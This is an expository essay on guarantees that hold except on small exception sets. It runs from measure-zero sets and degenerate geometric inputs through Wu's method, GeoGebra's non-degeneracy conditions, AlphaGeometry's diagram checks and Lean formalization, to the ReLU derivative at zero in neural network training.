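# Guarantees that hold almost everywhere, and the exceptional inputs where AI systems can still fail

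## What it means for a guarantee to hold almost everywhere

Two distinct lines in a plane meet in exactly one point, unless they are parallel. Much of mathematics consists of statements like this one, which are true in nearly every case they cover but have a few exceptions that authors sometimes forget to list. Engineers now prove statements of the same kind about software, including neural networks, the trained programs behind most current AI. Even when such a proof is sound, the system can still fail on an input the proof excluded. How reassuring the proof is depends on how few inputs it excludes, and at least as much on what determines which inputs the system receives.

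Algebra gives the exact exception in the example. If the lines are a₁x + b₁y = c₁ and a₂x + b₂y = c₂, solving for the meeting point means dividing by D = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. If D is not zero, there is exactly one solution, x = (c₁b₂ − c₂b₁)/D and y = (a₁c₂ − a₂c₁)/D. If D is zero, the lines are parallel and, because they are distinct, never meet. The correct theorem must therefore include the condition D ≠ 0.

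A *specification* is a precise statement of which inputs a property covers and what must be true of the system's output on them. For neural networks, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, write it as a pair (Φ, Ψ) of conditions on the input and output, respectively. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that Ψ holds for every input satisfying Φ. It returns either a certificate or a counterexample. A *guarantee* is a specification that someone has proved for a given system or shown to hold with a stated probability. The *exception set* contains the inputs where the guarantee does not hold or nobody checked it, and the *exception clause* is the part of the guarantee that describes them. For the two lines, the exception set is every pair with D = 0, and the clause is "unless they are parallel".

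Parallel lines are also a *degenerate input*, a limiting case that differs in kind from the inputs near it. If one of the lines is turned by even a tiny angle, the two lines meet, perhaps millions of miles away.

### Four meanings of "small"

Parallel pairs are intuitively rare, but "rare" has several exact meanings, and a set can be small in one sense and large in another.

A set has *measure zero* if it has no length, area or volume. More exactly, for any ε > 0, you can cover the set with balls whose total size is below ε. A point drawn from a smooth distribution, one without lumps of probability at particular places, lands in such a set with probability zero. An event with probability zero can still happen, since each point on a line has probability zero under such a distribution and every draw produces one of them.

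A set can instead have *low probability under a stated distribution*. This is the everyday meaning, and the only one of the four that refers to how inputs arise. The distribution is part of the claim because changing it can change the probability.

Another kind of set is contained in the zeros of a polynomial, as the parallel pairs are contained in the zeros of D. A statement is *generically true* if it holds everywhere except where some polynomial in the free coordinates, not identically zero, equals zero. Such exceptional sets have measure zero. *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) gives a short proof for real analytic functions, which include polynomials. Take a point where the function is zero. If its gradient there is not zero, the nearby zeros form a smooth sheet with one dimension fewer than the surrounding space, and therefore no volume. If the gradient is zero,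 some derivative of the function is zero at that point but has a nonzero gradient there, since otherwise the function would be zero everywhere. The point then lies on a sheet of that derivative's zeros. There are only countably many derivatives, so countably many sheets of no volume cover all the function's zeros.

The words "not identically zero" and "free" matter because without them the exception set can include every case. Suppose one line crosses three others. The three crossing points always lie on the first line, however one moves the lines, so a theorem that excludes collinear points excludes every case of this construction.

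Finally, a set is *nowhere dense* if every ball contains a smaller ball free of the set. The zeros of a non-zero polynomial are also nowhere dense, so any ball around an exception, however small, contains a smaller ball with no exceptions.

The rational numbers, the fractions of whole numbers, show how these meanings differ. They have measure zero, because if we list them in a sequence and cover the nth one with an interval of length ε/2ⁿ, the total length of the intervals is at most ε, for any ε > 0. Yet there is a rational number between any two real numbers, so every interval contains some. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, use this fact to construct a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. It is meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones, and it is right on every irrational number and wrong on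 every rational one. It scores perfectly on a test set of real numbers drawn at random, even though there are numbers it gets wrong arbitrarily close to every number it gets right.

This is a toy example, and Tanay and Griffin themselves ask why a trained network would follow such a strange rule. But computers mostly approximate the real numbers by *floating-point numbers*, a finite set of rounded values. Each is a whole number times a power of two, so all of them are rational. The classifier that is right with probability one would therefore be wrong on every floating-point input except zero.

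A line has no area, but a thin strip around it does, so random inputs occasionally land in the strip. Rounding can turn a line into such a strip. Kettner, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2006), in *Classroom Examples of Robustness Problems in Geometric Computations*, studied the standard formula for deciding whether a point lies to the left of a line, to the right of it or on it. They took the line through (12, 12) and (24, 24) and ran the formula on a grid of 256 by 256 neighbouring floating-point positions near (0.5, 0.5). In exact arithmetic, 256 of these 65,536 points lie on the line. They expected rounding to produce a band with nearly straight edges, but it produced irregular blocks and put some points on the wrong side of the line. With less tidy coordinates for the line, the formula still classified isolated points almost 100 grid steps away as lying on it.

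A hundred grid steps is only about 10⁻¹⁴, but a very thin exception set can still produce a very large error. The same team showed this by building inputs on which a program using this formula to find the outline of a set of points left out obvious corners. They searched for such inputs deliberately, so the result doesn't estimate how often the program fails in ordinary use.

The *Smith–Volterra–Cantor set* is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing the middle quarter, then a middle piece of length 1/16 from each of the two remaining intervals, then a middle piece of length 1/64 from each of the next four, and so on forever. The removed pieces have a total length of one half. The set is nowhere dense, and a uniformly random point in the original interval lands in it with probability 1/2.

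| Exception set | Measure zero? | Probability under a uniform distribution | Within the zeros of a non-zero polynomial? | Nowhere dense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal of the unit square | Yes | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Rationals between 0 and 1 | Yes | 0 | No | No |
| Strip of width 0.001 around the diagonal | No | About 0.14% | No | No |
| Smith–Volterra–Cantor set | No | 50% | No | Yes |

In practice, the strip around the degenerate inputs is often the concern, because a computation can go wrong near a degenerate input as well as exactly on it. The strip can also take up more volume than intuition suggests when there are many dimensions. *The probability that a small perturbation of a numerical analysis problem is difficult*, by Bürgisser, Cucker and Lotz, bounds the chance that an input drawn uniformly from a disc of radius σ on a sphere of dimension p falls within ε of the zeros of polynomials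 of degree at most d. When ε is small enough, the main term of the bound is 8pd·ε/σ. For example, the 100 by 100 tables of numbers that have no inverse are the zeros of a polynomial of degree 100 in the 10,000 entries, and they have measure zero. With σ at its maximum of 1, the bound allows up to about 0.8% of all 100 by 100 tables to lie within a relative distance of one billionth of a table with no inverse. The real share is probably far lower, but the bound rises with both the dimension and the degree, and knowing that a set has measure zero doesn't give you either.

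### Where a guarantee fails, and how often

An exception clause can specify where failures occur or only how often. When a theorem about two lines holds "unless D = 0", anyone can compute D for a particular pair and find out whether the theorem covers it. But nobody can tell from "correct on 99% of test images" whether the next image will be classified correctly.

Two classifiers can have the same error rate even though their errors are distributed very differently. For example, one classifier on the unit square might be wrong throughout a corner square of side 0.1, while another is wrong on 10,000 tiny squares of side 0.001, spaced evenly over the whole unit square. Both have an error rate of exactly 1%. Users can avoid the first classifier's errors by staying out of the corner, but every input to the second is within 0.007 of an error. The second classifier is roughly like image classifiers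 that a tiny, deliberate change to a picture can fool (researchers call the changed pictures adversarial examples).

Integrating the input distribution over the exception set gives the frequency of exceptions. That frequency alone is not enough to work out which inputs are in the set. It may also no longer hold if the distribution changes, whereas a correct description of the set stays true whatever inputs the system receives.

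The exception set does not have to be small. A common specification for image classifiers, which Ren and colleagues use as their example, is *local robustness*. Φ covers every image whose pixels each differ by at most ε from those of one reference image, and Ψ requires the network's label to stay the same. A proof of this leaves out nearly all possible images. It is still a good guarantee of its kind, because a program can instantly check whether a new image falls inside Φ, but its strength depends on whether Φ contains the inputs that matter.

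### The argument from smallness

People who rely on a guarantee with exceptions usually have an argument like this in mind, even if they rarely spell it out:

1. The exception set is small.
2. Inputs arrive without regard to it.
3. Therefore failures will be rare.

The second premise is the contested one, and probability theory can make it precise. Let E be the exception set, and suppose that the inputs follow a distribution whose density is nowhere greater than M, where M = 1 would mean an even spread over a region of volume one. The chance of failure is then at most M times the volume of E. If the volume is zero, the chance of failure is zero for any finite M. If the volume is one millionth, the bound depends heavily on M, since a distribution a million times denser on E than an even spread can produce an input in E every time. If the inputs have no density, because they sit on a grid or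 because somebody chooses them one by one, the bound does not apply, even when E has volume zero.

The premise fails if an attacker chooses the input. Anderson and Needham (1995), in *Programming Satan's computer*, discuss cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges by which computers identify their users and authenticate transactions. Many consist of only two to five messages, yet people kept finding bugs in well-known ones years after publication. They attribute this to an opponent who can alter messages at will, so that the designer is in effect programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, draws the same contrast with Murphy's computer, where faults strike at random. The volume of the exception set is a fair measure of danger when faults are random, but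 against an attacker it matters only so far as it makes the exceptions harder to find. Publishing a polynomial whose zeros are the exceptions helps both sides, because it may make them easy for an attacker to find and also lets a defender reject them.

An optimizer, meaning any procedure that searches many candidates and keeps the one with the best score, can select an exception even when nobody intends harm. Suppose one candidate in a million is an exception, and exceptions score higher than everything else, say because the scoring program is wrong there. A search that draws n candidates independently ends on an exception with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. That probability is one in a million for a single draw, 63% for a million draws, and above 99.99% for ten million. If exceptions score no better than other candidates, searching harder does not favour them, and if they score badly, it makes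 them less likely to be selected.

Exceptional inputs can also arise in ordinary use, without anyone looking for them. Two lines drawn at random are parallel with probability zero, but an architect's floor plan is full of parallel lines because builders want parallel walls. *On Degeneracy in Geometric Computations*, by Burnikel, Mehlhorn and Schirra, gives an example in which nobody arranges the points. If you pick 100 pixels at random on a screen with coordinates from 0 to 1023, very likely three of them lie on one line. For points with smoothly distributed real coordinates, the probability would be zero. The same polynomial tests whether three points lie on a line in both cases, but pixels have only whole-number coordinates, and 100 points contain 161,700 triples.

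Adding a little random noise to every input may make the premise true. This is the idea behind *smoothed analysis*, which Bürgisser and colleagues compare with two older approaches. Worst-case analysis looks at the most damaging input. Average-case analysis takes the expected damage under a chosen distribution, and they consider the arbitrariness of that choice its most noticeable shortcoming. Smoothed analysis lets an adversary pick the input, shifts it at random by up to σ, and takes the expected damage over those shifts. Their bound depends on ε/σ, so the protection weakens as the noise shrinks, and the bound gives no guarantee once σ is as small as ε.

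Adding noise also changes the problem being solved. Burnikel and colleagues make this objection to a related technique, which shifts the input by infinitely small amounts. If one line segment ends exactly on another, the shift may separate them, and the program then misses a crossing that its user wanted to know about. They preferred to handle degenerate inputs directly. In one of their programs, which finds where segments cross, this took about 100 of 581 lines of code. Removing an exception this way is better than describing it, when it is possible, but it requires knowing the right answer for the degenerate case. Sometimes there is no right answer, as when a program is asked for the meeting point of two parallel lines.

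So we can conclude little from the size of an exception set until we know where the inputs come from. Four questions help us judge a particular guarantee. What is in the exception set? Does the exception clause describe the set by location, by frequency, or not at all? Who or what picks the inputs? Did any input reach the exception set, either in ordinary use or in a laboratory where researchers were looking for one?

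## Geometry provers and the conditions they add to theorems

Euclid's method for bisecting a segment begins by building an equilateral triangle on it. If the segment's endpoints coincide, no such triangle exists, but Euclid does not mention this case in the *Elements*. Any reader can supply the missing condition. This is harder in a long proof that applies earlier theorems to triangles and circles constructed along the way, because an ordinary starting figure can lead to a constructed triangle whose corners all lie on one line.

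Wu Wen-tsün, a Chinese mathematician who devised a method for proving geometry theorems by computer in the late 1970s, thought traditional proofs had a serious defect. He complained that when a proof calls on other theorems, one cannot "determine ahead of time whether or not the degenerate cases will occur" (quoted in Avigad, Dean and Mumma, 2009, *A formal system for Euclid's Elements*). He added that nobody has an effective way to judge how far to restrict a theorem so that it becomes true.

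Avigad and colleagues, who turned Euclid's style of proof into a formal system, think that Wu overstates the case, at least against Euclid. For most of Euclid's proofs, it is enough to assume that the construction is suitably generic. They found one mild exception, the proof that an angle can be bisected, where Euclid should have added a few words, and they know of no proof that needs substantial changes. Still, their own system states every such assumption as an explicit hypothesis. Wu was also writing about geometric proof in general, not just Euclid's. Degenerate figures are rare among figures drawn at random, but the earlier steps of a proof determine which figures the later steps must handle, and they may force a degenerate one.

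### Wu's method

Wu's method replaces the figure with polynomial equations and the proof with a kind of long division. Marić, Petrović and colleagues (2012) explain its simplest form in *Formalization and Implementation of Algebraic Methods in Geometry*. Each point gets coordinates, which are named u₁, u₂ and so on if they can be chosen freely, and x₁, x₂ and so on if they depend on the construction. Each hypothesis becomes an equation with zero on one side, and the conclusion becomes g = 0.

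The program then combines the hypotheses into *triangular form*, where each equation introduces exactly one new dependent coordinate, so one could solve them one after another.

Instead of solving them, the program divides g by the polynomials of the triangular form, starting with the coordinate that came in last. Ordinary division would create fractions whenever the leading coefficient of the divisor (the factor in front of the highest power of the new coordinate) is an expression such as u₁. *Pseudo-division* avoids the fractions by first multiplying g by that coefficient, as often as necessary. The result is an identity

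c·g = h₁f₁ + … + hₖfₖ + r,

where f₁ to fₖ are the polynomials of the triangular form, h₁ to hₖ are the quotients, c is a product of leading coefficients and r is the remainder. Suppose that r is zero. In any figure that satisfies the hypotheses, all the f's are zero as well, so c·g = 0. A product is zero only if one of its factors is, so g = 0 wherever c ≠ 0. The theorem therefore holds under the *non-degeneracy condition* c ≠ 0, and the program gets this exception clause from the division itself, without anyone having to think of the exceptions beforehand.

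A nonzero remainder does not necessarily mean that the theorem is false. The simple form of the method is incomplete, and even the complete form works with complex numbers, so it cannot prove a theorem that holds for all real figures but has a complex counterexample. The method uses complex numbers because Wu noticed that a remarkable number of theorems remain true for complex coordinates, where the algebra is much easier.

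Without the conditions the method would prove very little. Dongming Wang explains in *On Wu's Method for Proving Constructive Geometric Theorems* that most theorems "are actually only generically true". His own program, built on Wu's principles, proved more than a hundred non-trivial theorems. The hardest, with 30 polynomials in 36 variables, took about 14 hours on a 1980s IBM computer. The program also checked whether the hypotheses force a leading coefficient c to be zero. If they do, the condition c ≠ 0 excludes every figure and the proof covers nothing, as in the earlier example of three points that always lie on a line. To find out what happens in a degenerate case, Wang advises adding the equation for that case to the hypotheses and running the program again.

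### The diagonals of a parallelogram

Take the theorem that the diagonals of a parallelogram bisect each other. Put A at (0, 0), B at (u₁, 0) and C at (u₂, u₃). Let D = (x₁, x₂) be the corner opposite A, and let N = (x₃, x₄) be the point where the diagonals AD and BC cross. This choice of axes loses nothing, because one can slide and turn any parallelogram into this position. There are four hypotheses:

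- AB is parallel to CD: u₁(x₂ − u₃) = 0
- AC is parallel to BD: u₃(x₁ − u₁) − u₂x₂ = 0
- N lies on AD: x₁x₄ − x₂x₃ = 0
- N lies on BC: u₃(x₃ − u₁) − (u₂ − u₁)x₄ = 0

If u₁ is not zero, the first equation gives x₂ = u₃. The second then becomes u₃x₁ = u₃(u₁ + u₂), so x₁ = u₁ + u₂ if u₃ is not zero. With these values the third equation is (u₁ + u₂)x₄ − u₃x₃ = 0. Adding it to the fourth cancels x₃ and leaves

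2u₁x₄ = u₁u₃.

The only dependent coordinate here is x₄, the height of N. The fourth equation introduces x₃, which completes the triangular form. Its last two polynomials are f₃ = 2u₁x₄ − u₁u₃ and f₄ = u₃(x₃ − u₁) − (u₂ − u₁)x₄.

The theorem is true if N is the midpoint of BC, that is, if 2x₄ − u₃ = 0 and 2x₃ − u₁ − u₂ = 0. (The midpoint of AD is the same point, since D is at (u₁ + u₂, u₃).) Pseudo-division gives

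u₁(2x₄ − u₃) = f₃

u₁u₃(2x₃ − u₁ − u₂) = 2u₁f₄ + (u₂ − u₁)f₃

with no remainder in either case. So the diagonals bisect each other whenever u₁ ≠ 0 and u₃ ≠ 0.

If u₁ = 0, the points A and B coincide. The equation for the height of N becomes 0 = 0, so N can have any height. For example, A = B = (0, 0), C = D = (0, 2) and N = (0, 7) satisfy all four hypotheses, although N is not between B and C. If u₃ = 0, all the points lie on one line. The height of N is then usually zero, which is correct, but nothing fixes its position along the line. With B = (2, 0), C = (1, 0) and D = (3, 0), the point N = (5, 0) satisfies the hypotheses, but the midpoint of BC is (1.5, 0).

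Both exceptions arise because the equations are weaker than the geometric statements they translate. Marić and colleagues point out that the usual equation for "parallel" also holds when one of the two segments is a single point.

Other translations of the same theorem have different exceptions, or none. *GraATP* (2014), which describes a different kind of geometry prover, uses this theorem to illustrate coordinates. It puts the corners in the same positions but expresses "parallel" as equality of slopes. The slope of AC is u₃/u₂, which is undefined when u₂ = 0, so this version leaves out rectangles, even though their diagonals also bisect each other. One can also define D as the point (u₁ + u₂, u₃) and claim that AD and BC have the same midpoint. That version is true for all values of u₁, u₂ and u₃, even when the parallelogram is flat.

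Some conditions are added before the division starts. *Proving olympiad geometry theorems on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) illustrates Wu's method by proving that the diagonals of a square are perpendicular. One hypothesis becomes x₄(x₃ − x₁) = 0, and the researchers exclude the degenerate case x₄ = 0 by hand to continue with the other factor. Such a condition may not appear among the leading coefficients, so a complete exception clause has to list both the conditions added before the division and those that come from the leading coefficients.

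### Theorems that are true on parts

The figures that satisfy a set of hypotheses can form several separate families, which algebraists call *irreducible components*. The equation xy = 0, for example, has two components, the horizontal axis and the vertical axis. Kovács, Recio and Vélez (2018), in *Detecting truth, just on parts*, call a component degenerate if the free coordinates satisfy some non-trivial polynomial relation everywhere on it, such as u₁ = 0. They sort theorems into these classes:

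| Class | Where the conclusion holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always true | In every figure that satisfies the hypotheses | AD and BC have the same midpoint if D = (u₁ + u₂, u₃) |
| Generally true | Throughout every non-degenerate component | The parallelogram theorem, stated with parallel sides |
| Generally false | Throughout none of the non-degenerate components | The diagonals of a parallelogram are perpendicular |
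| True on parts, false on parts | Throughout some non-degenerate components but not others | The two circles below |

Even well-established theorems are rarely always true in this sense, because their equations usually fail to exclude some degenerate figure. The third class can include theorems that hold in many cases. For example, the statement that a parallelogram's diagonals are perpendicular is true for every rhombus, but most parallelograms are not rhombi.

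To illustrate the last class, Kovács and colleagues draw two circles of radius √3, one around A = (0, 0) and the other around B = (2, 0). The circles meet at (1, √2) and (1, −√2). Let E and F each be a point where the circles meet, and ask whether AE is parallel to BF. Anyone who draws this will probably put E at one crossing and F at the other, which makes the lines parallel. But E and F satisfy the same equations, so they may also be the same crossing, and then the lines are not parallel. Of the four ways to place E and F, two make the claim true and two make it false. The figure has no free coordinates, so no condition on them can exclude the false cases. One has to notice that the theorem needs the extra hypothesis E ≠ F.

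Since March 2018, GeoGebra, a free mathematics program with millions of users, has distinguished statements that are generally true, generally false, and true on parts. Before that, it reported statements that are true on parts as false. It tests a statement with two calculations, in which the equation g = 0 expresses the conclusion. The first adds the equation g·t = 1, with a new variable t, to the hypotheses. No value of t satisfies this equation when g = 0, so the solutions are exactly the counterexamples. The program then eliminates every variable except the free coordinates. If a non-zero polynomial remains, every counterexample lies among its zeros, and the statement is generally true. The second calculation adds g = 0 instead, so the solutions are the figures in which the conclusion holds. If a non-zero polynomial remains after elimination, the statement is generally false. If neither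 calculation leaves a non-zero polynomial, the statement is true on parts.

All of this depends on which coordinates one declares free. Kovács and colleagues give a toy example with hypothesis xy = 0 and conclusion y = 0. If x is free, the vertical axis is degenerate, because x is zero everywhere on it. That leaves the horizontal axis, where y = 0 holds, so the theorem is generally true. If y is free instead, the horizontal axis is degenerate and the theorem is generally false. If both axes count as non-degenerate, the theorem is true on parts.

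The parallelogram is a less artificial example of the same problem. Three numbers, u₁, u₂ and u₃, determine a proper parallelogram. If the figure is flat, with u₃ = 0, one can choose u₁, u₂, x₁ and x₃ independently, because D and N can be anywhere on the line. The flat solutions of the four equations therefore form a family with four dimensions, one more than the proper parallelograms. If someone declared those four coordinates free, the proper parallelograms would be degenerate by the definition, because they satisfy the relation x₁ = u₁ + u₂, and the theorem would be generally false.

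A person working by hand would not choose these coordinates, but would naturally use those of the points that can be placed freely. A program has to be told which coordinates are free, or guess. Even the natural choice sometimes has the wrong number of coordinates, so GeoGebra compares that number with the dimension of the whole solution set and, if they differ, advises the user to check the construction for degeneracies. The four parallelogram equations would fail this check. Kovács and colleagues report the same difficulty with Euler's formula about the inscribed and circumscribed circles of a triangle. With two corners fixed, the solution set should have two dimensions, for the position of the third corner, but it has three unless a hypothesis is added that the third corner is off the line through the other two.

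### Conditions with no geometric meaning

Even when a theorem is generally true, there can be many correct ways to write its exception clause. *GeoGebra Tools with Proof Capabilities* (Kovács and Sólyom-Gecse, 2016) gives an example involving inversion, which reflects points in a circle. The circle has centre A and passes through B, and a line is drawn through B and C. Inversion turns the line into a circle, unless the line passes through A. To prove this, GeoGebra takes an arbitrary point D on the line, sets up six equations and eliminates six dependent coordinates. This gives 13 candidate sets of conditions, each of which would be enough to make the theorem true.

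The first candidate requires that C is not at A and that D's horizontal coordinate is not zero. With A at the origin, the second requirement means that D is not directly above or below A. Whether that is so depends on how one turns the page, and turning the page does not affect whether a geometry theorem is true. The twelfth candidate is a long polynomial that mixes coordinates of B, C and D. GeoGebra selects the thirteenth, which with B = (v₃, v₄) and C = (v₅, v₆) is

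(v₃² + v₄²)²(v₃v₆ − v₄v₅) ≠ 0.

For real coordinates, this means that A and B are different points and that A, B and C are not on one line. Kovács and Sólyom-Gecse justify the choice by its "geometrical meaning, simplicity and being fully synthetic", where "synthetic" means that the condition can be stated without coordinates. The whole computation takes less than half a second. Each of the 13 candidates is sufficient by itself, so a true exception must violate all of them. Whichever one the program prints therefore rules out every true exception, but it may also exclude figures for which the theorem holds.

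Geometry provers can add conditions that a theorem doesn't need. In Simson's theorem, the feet of the perpendiculars from a point on a triangle's circumcircle to its three sides lie on one line. With A = (0, 0), B = (0, u₁) and C = (u₂, u₃), Marić and colleagues get six conditions from Wu's method. One is u₃ ≠ u₁, which means that the triangle has no right angle at B. (They attach this meaning to another condition on their list, whose polynomial is actually the square of the length BC.) But the theorem also holds for right-angled triangles, which are not degenerate. When they constructed C so that the angle at B was a right angle and ran the method again, it proved the theorem with only trivial conditions. The original condition arose because the method divided by u₃ − u₁. In general, such conditions are sufficient, but finding out whether they are also necessary takes extra work.

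Translating conditions back into geometry is a separate problem. The program that Marić and colleagues wrote collects the points whose coordinates occur in a condition, then searches a list of possible relations between them, such as three points on a line or two perpendicular lines, for one with the same polynomial. For some conditions it finds none. In *Proving geometry statements of constructive type*, Chou and Gao generate the conditions directly in geometric form for a large class of theorems, which includes about 400 of the 600 that their program had proved. They showed that these conditions are sufficient in what they call the irreducible case.

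### What a random figure can show

Drawing a figure at random and measuring it, without all this algebra, is a surprisingly good test of generic truth. Suppose every dependent coordinate is a ratio of polynomials in the free coordinates, as it is for proper parallelograms. Substituting these ratios into the conclusion and clearing the denominators leaves a single polynomial P in the free coordinates, and the theorem is generically true exactly when P is identically zero.

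A polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots unless it is identically zero. The *Schwartz–Zippel bound* extends this to any number of variables. Let P be a polynomial of degree d that is not identically zero. If one draws each coordinate independently and uniformly from a set of S numbers, P equals zero with probability at most d/S.

For the false claim that the diagonals of a parallelogram are perpendicular, the polynomial in the coordinates used above is P = u₂² − u₁² + u₃². It has degree 2 and is zero exactly when the parallelogram is a rhombus. If a program draws the three coordinates at random from the whole numbers from 1 to 1000, the claim passes one test with probability at most 0.2% and two independent tests with probability at most four in a million. For a polynomial of degree 20 and whole numbers up to a million, the probability of passing three independent tests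 is at most 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The program must calculate exactly, with whole numbers or fractions, because rounded arithmetic cannot reliably distinguish zero from a very small number.

Testing enough figures can remove the doubt entirely. If P has degree at most 20 in each of three coordinates and is zero at all 9,261 points of a 21 by 21 by 21 grid, it is zero everywhere. Programs also use numerical tests as a quick filter. The program in *Automated Generation of Geometric Theorems from Images of Diagrams* (Chen, Song and Wang, 2014) reads figures from pictures and proposes theorems about them. It discards false proposals by checking numerical instances and attempts a symbolic proof only for the rest.

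But a test of this kind gives no information about the exceptions. The version of the parallelogram theorem with parallel sides fails when u₁ or u₃ is zero, while the version with D = (u₁ + u₂, u₃) never fails. Both versions lead to the same calculation for every proper parallelogram, so they pass the same tests. Drawing whole numbers from 1 to 1000 never produces zero, and if zero were included, u₁ = 0 would come up about once in a thousand draws.

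A numerical test can also miss an entire component. Kovács and colleagues construct a rhombus in GeoGebra by intersecting a line with a circle to find the fourth corner. The line meets the circle at two points, and the drawing uses the one that makes the diagonals perpendicular, which GeoGebra's numerical comparison confirms. If the other point is used, the two "diagonals" are parallel. When the user asks for a symbolic proof that the diagonals are perpendicular, GeoGebra reports that the claim is true on parts and false on parts.

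### Diagrams in AI geometry systems

Another limitation of Wu's method, which matters for competition problems, is that polynomial equations cannot express order, such as whether a point lies between two others or whether a triangle's corners run clockwise. Kovács and Sólyom-Gecse give the example of the theorem that a triangle's three internal angle bisectors meet in a point. The external bisector also satisfies an equation for the internal one, so GeoGebra "disproves" this true theorem by finding counterexamples among the external bisectors.

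AlphaGeometry, from Google DeepMind, takes facts about order from a numerical diagram. Its language model suggests extra points and lines, and its symbolic engine applies a fixed set of rules until it can derive nothing more. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, report that the second version solves 84% of the geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiads of 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the first.

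Their proofs record three kinds of diagram check. "Noverlap" means that two points are distinct, "sameclock" that two triples of points turn in the same direction, and "lessthan" that one distance is smaller than another. An optimizer produces the diagram by moving the points until they satisfy the problem's constraints. It minimizes a score that includes the term 1/(|AB|² + ε) for every pair of points that should be distinct, where ε is a small constant. This term grows as two points approach each other, so the optimizer avoids degenerate figures, whereas the search described in the previous section ended on exceptions because they scored well. The procedure found diagrams for 43 of 44 olympiad problems.

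How much a diagram check proves depends on what it checks. If two points are distinct in one exactly calculated figure, the polynomial for the square of their distance is not identically zero, so the points are distinct in almost every figure of the same component. A single figure is therefore good evidence that "noverlap" holds generically. But an orientation check in one diagram can leave out half of all figures. If A and B are fixed, the triangle ABC runs clockwise when C is on one side of the line AB and anticlockwise when it is on the other.

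Avigad and colleagues give an example of the difference between what a diagram shows and what follows from the hypotheses. Points c and d lie on opposite sides of the line through a and b, and e is the point where the line through c and d crosses that line. In a typical drawing, e lies between c and d and also between a and b. Only the first fact follows from the hypotheses, because c and d can be placed so that e falls outside the segment from a to b.

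*Euclean* (2026), a paper on translating geometry problems into the language of the proof checker Lean, lists three soundness problems in AlphaGeometry, taken from a discussion among Lean users. One is that the system determines orientation from a numerical diagram, so a proof's correctness may depend on random choices made in drawing the diagram. Another is that it checks conditions such as non-collinearity by inspecting an internal graph instead of deriving them. Both objections are reasonable, although AlphaGeometry2 at least writes its diagram checks into the proof, where a reader can find them.

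The remaining objection is that some of the inference rules are wrong, but the rule given as an example is correct for the *directed angles* that AlphaGeometry uses. Under this rule, if A, B, P and Q lie on a circle, the angle between PA and PB equals the angle between QA and QB. For ordinary angles this fails when P and Q are on opposite sides of AB, where one angle might be 50° and the other 130°. Directed angles have a sign and are treated as equal if they differ by 180°, so the two angles become 50° and −130°, which are equal. Directed angles let one rule cover both orders of the points, so there is less to read off the diagram.

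In Lean, a small trusted program checks every step of a proof without consulting a diagram, so the conditions must be in the statement or derived in the proof. *Euclean* lists the conditions its translations add to ordinary phrases. "Line AB" needs A ≠ B, "triangle ABC" needs the three corners not to lie on one line, and a circle needs a positive radius. A point P "on segment AB" becomes a point strictly between A and B. A statement that two circles meet must add that the distance between their centres is less than the sum of the radii and more than their difference. Nearly half of the roughly 178,000 translated problems contain an explicit hypothesis that some points are in general position.

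A language model writes these translations, and it often gets them wrong. Graduate students compared the translations of 180 competition problems with the originals. They found the first attempt faithful for 49% of the problems, and at least one of five attempts faithful for 73%. In another test, the researchers gave 100 translated problems to Aristotle, an AI prover. It proved 25 and left 19 undecided. The other 56 were false, were trivial because of an obvious mistranslation, or had a concrete counterexample. These figures include errors of every kind, so they don't show how many were due to a missing non-degeneracy condition.

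Lean's compiler does not reliably catch such omissions. It usually accepts a statement about the angle ABC even if nothing rules out A = B, because Lean gives undefined expressions a default value. When the researchers had the model sketch a proof first, to help it identify more of the unstated conditions, slightly fewer translations compiled (480 of 960, down from 500). But when human judges compared translations of 30 problems, they found that sketching first made seven wrong translations right and three right ones wrong.

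If a necessary condition is missing, the statement is false and Lean will accept no proof of it, so the mistake only wastes effort. An unnecessary condition is harder to notice because Lean still accepts the proof. *Euclean* warns that guarding against every edge case may introduce redundant or over-strong hypotheses. If a translator added u₂ ≠ 0 to the parallelogram theorem as a precaution, Lean would accept a correct proof, but the theorem would no longer apply to rectangles.

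## Theorems that hold for almost all network weights

A flat parallelogram is an exceptional input, but for some theorems about neural networks, the exceptions are settings of the *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes. Usually a program draws the weights at random and training then changes them step by step, so the question is whether this process can end at an exception. One such theorem is about the slopes that training relies on, and another is about whether a language model can confuse two different prompts.

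### A wrong slope at a corner

Training lowers a network's *loss*, a number that measures how bad its answers are. At each step, a program works out how steeply the loss changes with each weight, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The list of these slopes is the *gradient*, and the method is called *gradient descent*. The program calculates the gradient by *automatic differentiation*, which breaks the network into simple operations and combines their slopes using the chain rule of calculus.

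*ReLU*, one of the most common operations in neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 to the right of zero and 0 to the left, but it has no slope at zero, where its graph has a corner. Software has to use some number for the slope there, and the standard libraries use 0.

This can produce an error even if the function as a whole has no corner. One example is f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For positive x the second term is zero and f(x) = x. For negative x the first term is zero and f(x) = −(−x) = x. So f(x) equals x everywhere, and its slope is always 1. But the chain rule gives the slope as ReLU′(x) + ReLU′(−x), which is 0 + 0 = 0 at x = 0. Setting ReLU′(0) to 1/2 would fix this example, but ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) also equals x, and the chain rule would then give its slope at zero as 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4.

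Such errors occur only on a set of weights with measure zero. The chain rule is exact when every ReLU's input is nonzero, because each ReLU then either passes its input on or returns zero. An error therefore requires some ReLU's input to be exactly zero. In a region of weights where no other ReLU switches, that input is an analytic function of the weights, so by Mityagin's result its zeros either have measure zero or fill the region. If they fill the region, the input doesn't change with the weights, so the chain rule multiplies the ReLU's doubtful derivative by zero and no error results.

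Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues restate the full theorem, which two of them had proved earlier, in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021). It holds whatever number the software uses for ReLU's derivative at zero. They also show that if the starting weights and the step size are random, then with probability one this choice never affects training.

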